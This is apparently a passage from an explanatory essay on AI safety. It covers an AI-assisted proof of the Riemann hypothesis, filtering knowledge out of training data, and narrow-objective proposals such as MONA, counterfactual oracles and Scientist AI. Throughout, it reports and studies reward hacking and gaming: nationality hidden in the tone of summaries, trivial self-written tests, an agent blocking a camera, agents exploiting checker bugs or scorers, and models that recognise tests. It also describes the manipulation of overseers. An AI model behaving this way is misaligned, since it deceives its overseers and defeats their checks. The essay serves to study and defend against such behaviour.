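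The November proof relied more on its human partner. According to a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this one seems to have required Alpöge's expertise.

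Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.
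- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The volunteers ran the final checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

None of this required anybody to find the proof convincing. Alpöge did not release a conventional paper, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A system that can't explain itself can therefore still be extremely useful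 in mathematics. Explanation has a separate value, as an AI proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis showed in October. Human experts worked through that proof, and a mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A checker can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the two verified checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being explicitly asked. Exploiting a bug takes knowledge of software, so a STEM AI that knew nothing about people could still do it, and the remedy is a better checker.

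The proof supports Ngo's guess that the argument about dangerous plans fails for the Riemann hypothesis, at least for one real system. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Bostrom, like Minsky, imagined an AI that consumes its surroundings to prove the hypothesis. In Bostrom's version, it consumes the whole solar system. Claude didn't need to do anything like that, but the August attempt used dozens of cooperating copies, so it doesn't resemble the unagentic system Ngo had in mind.

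The case provides even less evidence about whether a system that knows little about people can be useful. It shows that a computer can check the result of a very hard task without human judgement, so training could reward success at the task without rewarding persuasion. But it doesn't show that a model could have found the proof without reading what people write. To test that, someone would have to train a comparable model only on formal mathematics and see how far it got.

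An older Google DeepMind experiment comes closer. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from scratch on 100 million computer-generated theorems, with no human proofs. Together with a program that makes logical deductions, the model solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. However, the researchers chose the formal language and the deduction rules, and olympiad geometry uses a small, fixed set of concepts. The Riemann proof drew on a large part of number theory, most of which exists only in human writing.

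People disagree about what the proof implies for other abilities. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including AI research. Williams thinks the kind of intelligence required may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If Yudkowsky is right, AI may also become very good at persuasion, which is easy to test, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment showed.

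### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can create gaps in a model's knowledge by removing the relevant text from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models knew far less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training often fail within a few dozen steps of further training.

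Two other studies suggest how much filtering can remove. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about them by about a third, without a significant effect on other tasks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering single words and word fragments instead of whole documents. This did less damage to other abilities and worked better in larger models. Their largest filtered model was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less computing power.

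These results are encouraging for subjects with clear boundaries, which human psychology lacks. A filter can recognise a paper on viruses, but novels, emails, court judgments and product reviews all contain evidence of what people believe and how they react. Deleting all of it would leave little except formal mathematics, program code without comments, and measurements. Deleting only psychology textbooks would remove the names of theories but leave most of the ability to predict people. The finding that filtering doesn't reduce performance elsewhere may therefore not hold for psychology.

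A narrower option is to remove information from training data that a model could use against its overseers. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, suggested in 2025 that developers filter out details of safety measures and ways to get around them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) varied how much models read about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced how often the models chose misaligned actions in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. The experiment mainly changed what the models were inclined to do, so it is poor evidence about whether they could still work out how people supervise them.

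Models can sometimes infer information that has been filtered out of their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had named it. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts. But ordinary text contains far more clues about human behaviour than the distances gave about the city.

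Models can also get information after training, by looking it up or through experience. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for information about the scorer while they worked, so filtering their training data would not have kept it from them. A developer who relies on a system's ignorance therefore also has to control everything it reads after training, including its users' replies. This is feasible for a theorem prover that exchanges files with a proof checker, but hardly feasible for an assistant that answers email.

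## Can the objective be narrowed without losing usefulness?

An assistant that answers email will learn how people react, no matter what its developers remove from its training data. The developers can still try to keep that knowledge from raising its score, by not scoring the results the knowledge would help bring about. Researchers have proposed objectives that ignore what happens after the current step, what happens outside a sealed room, or what people do after reading an answer. The most drastic proposal is to score only whether a prediction is true.

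### Approval instead of results

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions, and training strengthens the ones that led to reward, even if the reward arrived many steps later. A system can therefore learn to set up a trick early and profit from it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting off the delayed reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the senior author is Rohin Shah, who had defended partial measures against Yudkowsky in 2021. The two kinds of training score an action differently:

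- **ordinary training: reward now + all expected later rewards**
- **MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval**

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what the action actually leads to. The system can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the score for an action gives the system no reason to influence any later state or reward. The system still has a reason to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

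They tested this on loan applications, using Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the loan, earning a reward of 1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise. They had rigged the labels so that the applicant's cash flow predicted them 70% of the time and nationality predicted them every time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

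Ordinary training pushed the model's average score above 0.4, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's, and then to use that tone as a signal. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and the swap made no difference. The loan decision no longer affected the summary's reward, so the model had no incentive to slant the summary.

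MONA earns less reward here but does better at what the researchers wanted. The same happened in a programming task, where the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. The model with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' hidden ones.

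Exact figures are available for a third task, Camera Dropbox. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and push both into the hole for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the original team's published data and adds a test with an overseer that learned from examples.

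| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

A developer usually wouldn't have the ideal overseer, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. A learned overseer is closer to what a developer would have, but the agent was nearly useless with it. However, Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might have made the agent competent or led it to cheat. An agent that seldom finishes anything also has few chances to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

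The original experiments also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised (its horizon). With a longer horizon, the agent did the task better, but it eventually blocked the camera again. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave strong performance without cheating. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead, so a developer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes can't know how long a horizon is safe.

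The most informative experiment changed where approval came from. In the loan task, instead of having the overseer judge the summary, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model read it and make the decision, then used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The model soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would react to nationality. Its horizon was still a single step, but the reward for that step now depended on the result of the later decision.

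MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a brilliant move that leading Go players first took for a blunder, and a human overseer would probably have rated it poorly. A system trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the step, the system does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best step for the expert to continue from.

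MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that lists the correct answers to its tests, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, since developers could still detect and correct most cheating. By September 2026, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) had reported that AI agents often hard-code answers to tests or exploit the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. This weakens the case for waiting, but much of that cheating may take only one step, in which case MONA would not prevent it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies and explains that they are needed because rewarding only the final result leaves every earlier step unconstrained.

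### A computer in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system that plans over a whole conversation, called an episode, but chooses its actions only for the reward in that episode. A human operator sits with the computer in a room that no information can leave, types messages and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get no reward. Money or influence outside the room would come after the last reward, so it can't raise the system's score.

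Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in this argument. The system has to learn its world model from experience, which may fit two models equally well: one where the reward is the number the operator types, and one where it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. A system using the memory model could gain by persuading the operator to start something outside that later alters the memory. They conclude that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects does not prove that an agent in that situation will behave well.

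Their remedy is to favour world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. A model in which outside events affect the reward has to keep track of the outside world while the episode runs, so it should need more memory. They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the actions of the same episode. Their safety theorem is:

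**as β approaches 0, the probability that the system eventually uses only benign models approaches 1**

It requires three assumptions: that the true description of the world is among the models the system considers, that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, and that nobody tampers with the computer. A further theorem, on usefulness, shows that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some episodes to show it what to do, provided that the mentor's way of acting is among those the system considers.

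"Eventually" could be a long time, and the theorem guarantees nothing before then. Cohen and colleagues expect the system to learn early on that an open door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible but unproved. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a huge number of models. The support for the memory assumption is also thin, mainly a finding that memory use grew with the size of the environment among successful programs on a public leaderboard.

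Even if everything works as intended, the operator rewards answers that seem right. If the factory manager sat in the sealed room, he would still approve the misleading repair report. The paper calls such deception tolerable because people can discover it and try again, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. This works for a mathematical proof, which someone can recheck at leisure, but less well for a bridge design, because the system has no incentive either to make the bridge collapse or to prevent it.

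### An answer that counts only if nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, removed a causal route from the score instead of a stretch of time. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers a question and then a random event decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero and people read the answer. Occasionally the answer disappears unread, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome F and compares it with the answer o:

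**reward = I × S(F, o)**

I is 1 if the answer disappeared and 0 if people read it. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. Arrows show what affects what:

```
Ordinary oracle
  answer --> reader --> world --> score
  answer -----------------------> score

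Counterfactual oracle
  answer --> reader --> world
  answer -----------------------> score
  world with answer unread -----> score
```

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, in such a diagram with one decision, the system can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the score. An ordinary oracle's answer affects its score partly through the reader, so persuading the reader can raise the score. In the counterfactual design, no chain of arrows runs from the reader to the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world and the world where the answer goes unread side by side, and reaches the same conclusion.

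Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies whose investors believed what they read. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people read this. An oracle scored on answers that people read would do best to say 10.5, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

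The same change also removes the danger of the fatal diagnosis. However, the answer now describes a world slightly different from its readers' own. In the experiment, it was always too low by 30% of the unread profit. This difference can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. It also describes a variant in which answers disappear only inside the system's planning model, so users still receive every real answer.

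The original design has other practical drawbacks. It learns only from the answers that disappear, so 10,000 questions, each with a 1% chance of disappearance, yield about 100 scored answers. A machine must be able to check each outcome without human help, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a question about a medical treatment is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer disappears. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an answer disappears, because the first could anticipate that they would read the second one's answer. The largest drawback is in planning, because a plan that nobody reads has no results, so the score can't distinguish a good plan from a bad one.

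### Ignoring effects that pass through people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a related method that does allow planning. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The system scores each action as if the delicate part had turned out as it would have after some default action, while everything else responds normally to the action being scored.

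In the factory, the delicate part is the manager's opinion. Suppose the default is a plain summary that he approves with probability 0.6. The honest plan then scores 100 × 0.6 = 60, and the misleading report scores 90 × 0.6 = 54. A crude model of people produced the same scores, but here the system can predict that the misleading report would succeed and gets no credit for it.

The system also gets no credit for taking the manager's legitimate preferences into account. Suppose an honest report describes a plan that yields 90 but is easier on the staff, and the manager would approve it with probability 0.8. Proposing this plan would gain the factory 72 on average. But its path-specific score is only 54, so the system recommends the plan that yields 100, which gains the factory 60 on average.

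The system has no incentive to change people's beliefs or to avoid changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that it seldom goes badly wrong unless something pushes it deliberately. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people can think for themselves. The operator of a video service with a billion users might want stronger evidence of stability.

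The score is also difficult to calculate. Calculating it requires knowing what the delicate part would have been after the default action, and experiments generally can't show this for effects that unfold over more than one step. The designer needs a causal model of how people form their opinions, so withholding psychology from the system would make this protection harder to build.

### A predictor that pursues no outcome

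*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the furthest narrowing, which removes outcomes from the criterion altogether. Its *Scientist AI* combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training rewards only good explanations of data already collected, so the system can't raise its score by changing the world. When its answer might influence events, such as who will win an election, it can forecast what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

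This proposal does not weaken P from the general formula, which still includes an accurate model of people. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could understand liars without lying, just as a scientist can study an agent without acting like it. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, unlike a planner with a flawed score, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. But this argument is about the ideal solution, which a real network never fully reaches. The proposal is a research plan argued without equations, so it has no measured performance to compare with MONA's.

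The proposed system has three intended uses: helping human scientists, helping to build more advanced AI safely, and checking the actions of other AI agents. As a checker, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The checker needs a limit on retries as well as good predictions, because each extra attempt gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action through. If the checker wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

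### The user still chooses by results

To turn predictions into a plan, someone has to think of possible actions, ask what each would lead to and choose one. This again combines search, a world model and an objective, with the user supplying the candidate actions and the criterion for choosing. Tallinn made this point in 2011 with his "master" program that repeatedly queries a predictor. Software at the factory could ask a Scientist AI how the manager would react to each of 100,000 reports and send him the one with the highest expected output. The software would mislead the manager as reliably as the original system did, even though every prediction would be true.

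The objection applies in some form to every method here.

| Method | What the score leaves out | How results can return |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Later events, except as the overseer foresees them | Approval based on trial runs or real outcomes |
| Sealed room | Events outside | The operator uses the answers and returns with a new request |
| Counterfactual oracle | Effects of reading the answer | The user asks for many forecasts and acts on the most favourable |
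| Path-specific objective | Effects through people's opinions | Developers keep whichever version performs best in use |
| Scientist AI | All outcomes | Software searches through its predictions |

The frozen copy in the loan experiment shows that this can happen in practice.

One reply is that people can act on a predictor's answers without turning it into an agent. An agent steering towards a result adjusts its output to what people intend to do with it. If they become more suspicious, it tries something more convincing. A predictor's answer to a well-defined question stays the same whether people plan to follow it, ignore it or do the opposite. This is correct, but it shows only that the predictor itself is not an agent. Someone who asks it what code to put into a robot, and then installs whatever comes back, is relying on it to choose the code as well as to make predictions.

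A better reply is that people can now see the search. They can limit the number of candidates, read the scoring rule and stop the loop, none of which is easy when the search happens inside a single trained network. A person who compares 20 plans by hand has a search power of only 20. But companies will be tempted to automate the comparison, and then the limits on search will matter again.

There is also a gentler way to get plans from a predictor, which is to ask what plan probably came before a success. By the rules of probability,

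**P(harmful plan | success) ≤ P(harmful plan) / P(success)**

In the factory, we could ask which report the manager probably read, given that he approved it. The chance that the answer is a misleading report rises only from 0.01% to about 0.016%. The bound is p/g, the same ratio that limits a quantilizer, so it also gives little protection when successful plans are rare.

The most persuasive reply is that someone considering a plan can ask a predictor follow-up questions, such as whether the manager would feel deceived if he knew everything, or what the plan would do to the staff. A predictor that gains nothing from the plan's success has no reason to distort its answers, whereas a planner scored on results would choose its answers, like its plans, for their effect. A truthful predictor therefore makes it easier to check plans, including those from a less trustworthy system.

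The objection still refutes any claim that giving one part a narrow objective makes the whole arrangement safe. How much the narrow part helps depends on whether its users ask the right questions. That is hardest with the plans Yudkowsky worries about, because no human understands their steps well enough to know what to ask.

### Has the model adopted the narrow objective?

Those replies assume that the system has the objective its developers chose. The MONA theorem is about what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee what the trained model will do. A model may start MONA with habits or a "character" from earlier training, and may keep using tricks that MONA never rewarded. Similarly, the system that learned to collect keys pursued a goal that had only coincided with the reward.

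Changing the objective can have little effect on a model's behavior, as an accident in the loan experiment shows. In one run of ordinary training, the researchers mistakenly flipped the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before the experiment, so it rarely did so and training had little to reinforce.

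Training can also remove bad behavior that an agent has already learned. In one Camera Dropbox experiment, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA led it to do the task properly. But because this agent blocked the camera constantly, training had many chances to correct it. Training would not correct bad behavior that appears only in situations missing from the training data.

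A counterfactual oracle can't detect whether people will read its answer, so manipulation lowers its reward whenever it makes the answer less accurate. But if the oracle can phrase the same forecast in ten equally accurate ways, all ten earn the same reward, and training would not remove a habit of picking the most persuasive one. Restricting answers to numbers leaves much less room for this.

Developers can test for a wider objective if they know what to vary. Swapping the nationality exposed the slanted summaries because the researchers already suspected nationality. To test for a long horizon, they could let a model choose between a small reward now and a larger one after the episode ends, and see whether it ever chooses the larger one. But if a model acts on its wider objective in only one situation in 100,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests will miss it 99% of the time. A model that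 can recognise tests might also pass them all. In a planner with separate parts, a developer can read the scoring rule. In a single network, the evidence for a narrow objective is mostly that nobody has yet seen the model act on a wider one.
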